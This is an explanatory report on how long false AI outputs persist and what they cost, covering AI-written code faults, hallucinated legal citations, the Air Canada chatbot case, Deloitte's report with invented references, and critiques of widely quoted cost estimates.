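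The study checked only whether each fault was still in the latest version. Its totals don't show when the faults that had disappeared by then were removed, so nobody can add up their error-months. Liu and colleagues give dates for a few cases. Programmers fixed one fault within hours, another the next day and a third after 42 days. A fourth, a web request with no time limit that an AI tool wrote in December 2024, could leave a program waiting forever and was still in the latest version.

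About 89 per cent of the faults are "code smells", such as unused variables, which make code harder to maintain but don't necessarily stop it working. These are not false outputs in the ordinary sense. The closest equivalent to a false statement is a reference to something that doesn't exist, and there were 23,856 undefined variables or references. The 22.7 per cent survival rate therefore mainly reflects code smells, and the rate for serious faults could be quite different.

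Two of the researchers checked 99 faults by hand and found that 14 were false alarms. Programmers have no reason to fix false alarms, so these may stay in the code longer than real faults. The published accuracy figures imply that 48 of the 99 were still present, about twice the overall share of 22.7 per cent. The sample may not have been typical, but the gap is a reason to treat the overall share as a rough figure.

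The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether AI-written faults last longer than human-written ones. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) does compare AI and human code, in 215 projects, but it measures the time until somebody changed each line. A programmer may change a correct line to add a feature, so this measures how long code in general survives rather than how long faults do.

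The results for Devin, an agent that works largely on its own, depended heavily on the statistical method. When the researchers treated every line as independent evidence, Devin's lines changed sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects. That fell to 3 once they allowed for lines in the same project changing together. For agents working under closer human supervision, AI code generally stayed unchanged longer than human code with either method, though the size of the difference varied.

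Rahman and colleagues also re-examined a study by Xia and Miller, who had found that AI code received changes meant to fix a defect about 1.5 times as fast as human code did. That result depended on how one decides that a change is a fix. Simple keyword rules often gave different answers from people who read the changes. For example, the message "fix formatting" contains the keyword "fix" but may have nothing to do with an error.

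### False text that returns through training data

False text on the web can end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat it. Zhao and colleagues argue that this will happen with invented references, because developers train models on many of the same open-access papers. The researchers did not test whether any model had learned an invented reference.

Researchers have traced the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which has no meaning in science. ZME Science calls it a "digital fossil" and links it to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. Scanning software read across two columns of text and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The phrase later appeared in papers by Iranian authors, probably through a translation error, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

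The researchers who traced the nonsense phrase gave several models passages from the old papers to complete. GPT-3 and some later models produced the phrase, but the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not, which suggests that it entered the training data after GPT-2 and BERT were trained. The test is good evidence that models learned the phrase, but it doesn't show how many of the papers containing it got it from a model.

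Duration is harder to define in this case because the error exists in many copies. A library can correct a scanned page in minutes, but old copies remain in archives of web text. A model trained on those archives may keep producing the error until its developer retrains or withdraws it, much as an agent may keep using a false entry in its memory. Records therefore need a separate end date for each copy and each model, because correcting the original page removes the error only from that page.

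A distinctive phrase is much easier to trace than an ordinary false claim. If a later model gives the wrong dose of a drug, it may have learned the figure from an earlier model's output, learned it from a human's error or made the same mistake independently. Researchers could narrow down the source by searching dated copies of the web for the claim and testing models trained before and after it appeared. If models trained before it appeared make the same mistake, the web page containing the claim can't be the only source.

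### Errors that nobody has found

The main problem with all these records is that they include only errors that someone has found. Suppose a model produces 1,000 errors. People correct each of the 900 obvious ones within a day, but after two years they have found and corrected only 10 of the 100 subtle ones. The record then contains 910 errors, 99 per cent of which lasted less than a day, even though 9 per cent of all the errors are still uncorrected.

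The calculation with error-months accounts for errors that a researcher knows about but nobody has corrected. It leaves out the 90 undiscovered errors because they are missing from the data. The Wikipedia percentages also cover only hoaxes that editors eventually caught. Kumar and colleagues ran their software on Wikipedia's full history and found hoaxes that editors had missed.

Studies of software bugs can be biased in the same way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) starts from bug fixes and traces each bug back to the change that introduced it. Contributions from AI agents contained such changes less often than contributions from people did. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looked at the last change to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that change a third as often as expected from its share of all changes.

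Both results count against the idea that AI tools write unusually buggy code. But both methods miss bugs that nobody has fixed, and much of the AI-written code is recent, so people have had less time to find its bugs. The second study also found that bug fixes became a larger share of all changes in 18 of 20 projects after they adopted Claude Code. This could mean more bugs or more effort spent fixing them.

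Chance affects which errors people find. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found an invented reference under his own name. Google Scholar had notified him that a dentistry paper cited his work, and he didn't recognize the title of the cited work. Nobody gets such a notice when the cited author is invented too, so those references may last longer.

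A survey of the errors that exist on one particular day over-represents long-lived errors. Suppose a model produces ten errors every day, of which nine last one day and one lasts 100 days. On any given day, 9 short-lived errors and 100 long-lived ones are present. About 92 per cent of the errors in the survey would be long-lived, although such errors make up only 10 per cent of those the model produces. An archive of published papers can have this bias if authors removed many invented references before anyone searched it.

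The count also depends on how much evidence researchers require. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 were invented. In biomedicine, Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in just over three years of papers.

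Part of that difference comes from what the Topaz team could check. The team scanned 126 million references, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, but verified only 97.1 million. In a test, 91 per cent of the system's classifications were correct, but the test couldn't measure how many fabricated references the system missed. The Zhao team's figure has a different weakness, because any other cause of a rise in unmatched titles would inflate it.

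Two people can estimate how many errors they have both missed by searching the same documents separately. If one finds 60 errors, the other finds 40 and 24 are on both lists, the second person has found 24 of the first person's 60, or 40 per cent. If the second person also found 40 per cent of all the errors, there are 40 / 0.40 = 100 in total. Together they found 76, so about 24 remain. This works only if the searches are independent. If both people tend to overlook the same subtle errors, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

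In a better design, researchers would thoroughly check a random sample of a model's outputs on the first day, then follow the false ones whether or not anyone complained. They could do this quite easily for wrong film dates. If they found a wrong drug dose, they would have to warn the hospital, and the warning would end the observation. They could treat that error as censored on the day of the warning, but they would learn least about how long the most dangerous errors last.

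## Incident files and estimates of cost

Archives and edit histories show how long a false output lasted, but they rarely show who lost anything because of it. Incident databases and court records identify victims and sometimes the financial cost, but only for errors that caused enough trouble for somebody to report them. Surveys of workers pick up smaller losses but tend not to separate false outputs from other poor work.

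### Who the victims were in 499 incidents

*A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) analysed 499 incidents from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, two public databases where people submit cases and editors review them. The researchers kept only incidents in which generative AI (a system that produces text, images, audio or video) was at fault. Two of them labelled each incident with up to two kinds of harm, up to two groups of victims and every contributing failure. They practised together on a tenth of the incidents, labelled the rest separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

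Most of the incidents harmed people who had not used the system, mainly because 198 incidents (40 per cent) involved malicious use, largely deepfakes. These are fake recordings or images of real people, who usually have no connection to the software used.

False outputs contributed to 56 incidents, or 11 per cent. The researchers define "hallucination" as false, misleading or inaccurate claims presented as facts. It was the failure they most often linked to harm to the people and organisations that used or supplied the system, so the study's main finding is not evidence that false outputs mostly hurt bystanders.

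The labels may also miss some bystanders, because they could record only two groups of victims per incident. When a lawyer files a brief with invented cases, the lawyer may lose a client, the other side pays its own lawyers to look for the cases, and the judge loses time.

Where a report didn't establish whether anyone had come to harm, Li and colleagues assumed that someone had. One report described a chatbot that persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, and the researchers labelled the incident as if the advice had been wrong. This is a reasonable way to sort incidents into types, but it makes the labels unsuitable for adding up losses. The researchers counted 52 incidents with lost money or earnings but did not total the amounts.

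These databases are less likely to contain cumulative harm than any other kind. Both define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC's definition requires it to be sudden. Over-reliance and addiction each appear once among the 499 incidents. Li and colleagues acknowledge that harms that build up over months rarely appear in such files, and suggest that many of them may fall on users. If so, a complete count would show a larger share of the harm falling on people who use AI.

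### Invented citations in court

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public register of court decisions about AI-generated falsehoods, most of them citations of cases that don't exist. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, but not if the other side merely accused them of it. He makes a few exceptions for decisions in which the use of AI was alleged but never confirmed.

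The register contained 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90 per cent of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By June 2026 it had 1,600 from 35 countries, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The company Vaquill found 2,184 on the page dated 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. The register therefore grew by an average of about five decisions a day after December, although some of those added may have been written earlier.

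Lawyers account for a minority of the American cases. Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts 14 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to October. Most of the other cases presumably involve people who represented themselves.

One entry can cover many false statements. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case from May 2025, a lawyer used three AI tools to produce an outline for a brief. According to Charlotin, colleagues at two law firms copied its invented citations and quotations into the brief, and nobody checked them. A special master, an official who helps the judge manage a case, pointed out two problems. The lawyers corrected those, but their revised brief still contained six AI-generated errors. The partial correction may have made the remaining errors look as if someone had checked them.

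The two firms had to pay $31,100, and the special master also struck out the briefs and refused the evidence they had asked for. The payment is a precise figure but a weak estimate of the harm. Courts set penalties partly to punish and deter, so the same false citation can lead to a reprimand for one lawyer and a large payment for another. The client who didn't get the evidence may have lost more than either firm, or nothing if the request would have failed anyway.

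The register lists no monetary cost for most of the wasted work. In a January 2026 ruling, New York judge Linda Kevins warned that invented citations waste the time and money of the court and the opposing party, and could harm the reputation of judges credited with rulings they never wrote. The judge and the opposing lawyers are what *AI Debt* calls burden bearers.

### Why more cases need not mean a higher error rate

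Neither the 56 incidents nor the 2,184 court decisions can give an error rate, because nobody knows the denominator, such as the number of briefs that people wrote with AI. The numerator is also incomplete, because it leaves out false citations that no one noticed or that the parties dealt with before a judge wrote about them.

The number of recorded incidents can rise while the error rate falls. Suppose lawyers file 100,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 1 per cent contain an invented case. Judges notice and discuss 2 per cent of those 1,000 briefs in their decisions, which adds 20 decisions to the register. The next year, lawyers file a million such briefs and only 0.5 per cent contain an invented case, but judges have become more suspicious and discuss 4 per cent of the 5,000 bad briefs. The register gains 200 decisions, ten times as many as the year before, although an AI-assisted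 brief is now half as likely to contain an invented case.

Something like this could explain part of the rise from 14 to 207 US decisions involving lawyers, but so could a real increase in carelessness. The register is consistent with both explanations, and distinguishing them would require checking every citation in a random sample of filings.

Some kinds of error are also more likely to be reported than others. A fake court case is easier to prove and makes a better story than a slightly wrong summary of a real one. The wrong summary may do more damage, because the opposing lawyer will find the case where the brief cites it and may not notice the error. Li and colleagues add that employees who use AI against their employer's rules have good reason to conceal it. The databases will therefore contain few of their mistakes, however common they are.

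### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Individual cases can provide details that are missing from the counts. One of the best known is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline did not accept applications after the trip. Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto that day and a return flight on 16 November, then applied for the refund on 17 November. Air Canada admitted on 8 February 2023 that the chatbot's words were misleading but still didn't pay. A year later, a tribunal ordered it to pay.

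The chatbot may have been an older kind of program that selects from replies written by staff, rather than a language model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The case is still useful because the tribunal had to put a dollar amount on one person's reliance on a false answer.

That price, the severity, was 650.88 Canadian dollars. The tribunal subtracted what Moffatt would have paid at the bereavement fare from what Moffatt did pay. Its own itemized figures give a slightly different result:

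| | Paid | At the bereavement fare |
|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto | C$794.98 | C$464.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver | C$845.38 | C$505.25 |
| Total | C$1,640.36 | C$969.48 |

The difference is C$670.88. The tribunal made two slips of ten dollars in its addition, both in the airline's favour.

The sum also depends on what Moffatt would have done with a correct answer. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare. Moffatt might have applied for the reduction before travelling, which is close to what the tribunal assumed, or might have stayed at home, kept the whole C$1,640.36 and missed the trip. Estimating the loss in the second case would require a value for the trip itself, which no court document contains.

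The false answer went uncorrected for at least 89 days, from the first booking to the airline's admission. Moffatt's whole loss had occurred by the second booking, five days after the first, so correcting the chatbot on 17 November could have helped only other customers. The decision contains no information about them. If the chatbot misled 200 others who each lost the same amount, their losses would total about C$130,000. The decision also gives no date for the chatbot's correction. In February 2023 the airline's representative wrote only that Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

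The known dependents are the two tickets and the refund application. The three months of emails and the tribunal case that followed are better counted as repair. The tribunal added C$125 for its fees and C$36.14 in interest, bringing the total to C$812.02. Nobody has published a figure for the time that Moffatt, the airline's staff and the tribunal spent on the dispute, but that time could easily be worth more than the fare.

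### Deloitte's footnotes

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte in December 2024 to review a computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare. Deloitte's report, dated 4 July 2025, cited works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment.

The false outputs came late in the work. In a letter that Australia's Department of Finance released, Deloitte said its staff had used ChatGPT and an in-house tool to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the results and corrected some errors but missed others.

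DEWR published the report on 14 August. The same day, the head of the department announced in DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) that work on the report's urgent recommendations had already begun. Emails released by DEWR show that on 22 August a journalist asked about references that a welfare academic had questioned. The department published a corrected report on 3 October, 42 days after the journalist asked and 91 days after the date on the original.

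The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026 "to address identified corrections", according to the report's download page, DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025). The page doesn't specify what changed, so the department may have corrected AI errors that the first correction missed, or ordinary mistakes. The AI errors therefore stayed in the published report for either three months or seven.

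One invented book accounts for much of the spread of false citations within the report. Six footnotes cite page numbers in *The Rule of Law and Administrative Justice in the Welfare State*, supposedly by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford. Deloitte's list of corrections, included in correspondence released by DEWR, replaces all six citations with the same real book chapter, which Crawford co-wrote, and gives no page numbers. The list doesn't show whether the chapter supports the six different sentences that now cite it. If it doesn't, Deloitte replaced a nonexistent source with a real one but left the claims unsupported.

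Deloitte has maintained that the errors did not affect its findings or recommendations. This is plausible, since its staff used these tools for the citations after they had done the review. If they had already reached their conclusions, the recommendations did not depend on the nonexistent book attributed to Crawford. But Deloitte is not a neutral judge, and its first assessment was too narrow. On 22 August it assured the department that the errors were limited to footnotes and the reference list. Five days later the journalist asked about the invented quotation, and in September Deloitte conceded that the summary of that court case, in the body of the report, also contained errors.

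No document shows that a welfare recipient lost a payment because of the false references. DEWR had already paused payment reductions and cancellations for people who failed to meet their obligations. It worried about damage to the report's credibility. Such damage is a real harm to a government trying to reassure people about a faulty system, but nobody has measured it.

The documented sum is a refund of the final instalment of Deloitte's contract. DEWR demanded the return of that instalment, A$97,587.11, in September. CFO Dive reported in October that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, about 22 per cent of a contract worth around A$440,000. The refund can't serve as an estimate of the harm because the parties had fixed the size of the instalment before the errors came to light, and it didn't depend on how many references were invented.

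The repair took a good deal of unpriced work. DEWR's staff checked each footnote and marked it as accurate or in need of review. Deloitte ran a separate review under its chief risk officer. In a letter of apology to the head of DEWR, the firm's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, admitted that staff had not followed appropriate review processes (Deloitte, 2025). According to the *Australian Financial Review* story *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), the Department of Finance also wrote to every federal agency that had engaged Deloitte in the past year to ask about the quality of its work. Those agencies had to consider reports that may have contained no false outputs.

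The two cases leave different gaps:

| | Air Canada | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | C$650.88 for one customer | No documented loss to a welfare recipient |
| First reliance | 11 November 2022 | By 14 August 2025, if acting on the report counts |
| Correction | Date unknown, airline admitted the error after 89 days | 3 October 2025, with further corrections on 3 February 2026 |
| Known dependents | Two tickets and a refund application | Six footnotes citing one invented book |
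| Unknown dependents | Other customers who got the same answer | Other work that relied on the false references |
| Repair cost | C$125 in fees, staff time unknown | Unknown, with work by Deloitte and several departments |
| Payment | C$812.02 ordered, including damages | About A$97,600 refunded |

Neither case has enough documented values to calculate its cumulative harm, even though both produced far more paperwork than an ordinary mistake would. The most serious gaps are the number of other customers for Air Canada and the cost of the repair for Deloitte. Each company could probably estimate its missing figure from its own records.

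### Three widely quoted cost figures

Surveys seem to avoid such gaps because they can include losses too small to reach a court. Articles about the cost of AI errors often repeat three figures, but only one comes from a study that readers can examine.

The figure of 186 dollars per employee per month comes from *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article by Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues. The researchers came from Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching. They surveyed 1,150 full-time desk workers in the United States about "workslop", their term for AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't do enough to advance a task. About 40 per cent had received some in the previous month. Recipients estimated that each instance took an average of one hour and 56 minutes to deal with, and the researchers calculated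 the monthly cost from these estimates and the workers' salaries.

Workslop can include a memo with a false sales figure or one that is accurate but useless. The published estimate doesn't separate the two, so it doesn't measure the cost of false outputs alone. Recipients also had to judge for themselves whether AI had produced the work, so some of what they counted may have been written without it.

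The usual wording, "per employee", is wrong as well. The article estimates that workslop costs an organisation with 10,000 workers more than 9 million dollars a year. That follows only if the 186 dollars apply to the 41 per cent of workers who receive it:

10,000 × 0.41 × 186 × 12 = about 9.15 million dollars

Averaged over all employees, the cost is about 76 dollars a month each. Multiplying 186 dollars by the whole workforce would give 22.3 million dollars, nearly two and a half times the correct figure.

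The second figure, about 14,200 dollars per employee per year, is supposed to be the cost of checking AI output and dealing with hallucinations. Web articles usually credit it to Forrester, a market research company, but there appears to be no published study with a sample, a questionnaire or a calculation. The figure often appears beside a claim that workers spend 4.3 hours a week checking AI output, or about 224 hours over 52 weeks. Dividing 14,200 dollars by those hours gives 63.50 dollars an hour, so someone may have multiplied the hours by a wage. If so, the total includes weeks when employees are on holiday.

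Even a sound estimate of checking time would not measure the harm from false outputs, because people have to check true answers too when they don't know in advance which ones are false. If a model improved from 90 to 95 per cent accuracy and employees kept checking everything, they would spend about the same amount of time checking, although the number of errors had halved.

The third figure is an estimate that hallucinations caused 67.4 billion dollars in losses worldwide in 2024. Articles tend to attribute it to AllAboutAI, a website that reviews AI products. There seems to be no public list of losses, sample of companies or method of extrapolation, so readers cannot tell whether the figure includes the cost of checking outputs, lawsuits, lost sales or all three.

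The two figures are also hard to reconcile. At 14,200 dollars each, 4.7 million employees would account for the whole 67.4 billion, and far more people than that use AI at work. Either the worldwide total leaves out most of the checking, or at least one of the two numbers is badly wrong. Until someone publishes the methods, neither belongs in an estimate of cumulative harm, even as a rough upper or lower limit.

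### Adding survey costs to incident losses

Adding the everyday losses from the surveys to the larger losses in incident files can count the same hour or dollar twice.

Suppose a consultant sends a client an AI-written report with a false market figure. One of the client's employees spends two hours tracing the mistake, at a cost of 100 dollars, and the consultant refunds 5,000 dollars. A journalist writes about it, and an incident database records a loss of 5,100 dollars. That month, the employee reports the same two hours in a survey on poor AI output. Adding the survey's total to the database's counts the 100 dollars twice.

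The refund can cause a larger error because it moves a 5,000-dollar loss from the client to the consultant. If the client lists the wasted fee as a loss and the consultant lists the refund, a researcher who adds both will report 10,000 dollars. The Air Canada and Deloitte payments also transfer losses. Air Canada's C$650.88 in damages compensates for Moffatt's loss and shouldn't be added to it.

Two surveys can also overlap. An employee who finds an invented source while checking a document and spends an hour replacing it might report that hour as checking in one survey and as rework in another. Nobody can subtract the overlap from the published averages, because they don't show what each person included.

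Some of these costs can be added together, such as the wages of a hospital's extra pharmacists and the injuries from the wrong doses they miss. To add them safely, a researcher would have to know who bore each cost, which false output caused it and whether anyone reimbursed it. Court records often contain all three facts for a single case. A survey could also collect them by asking employees to describe the last false output they dealt with, instead of asking them to estimate a month's lost time from memory.
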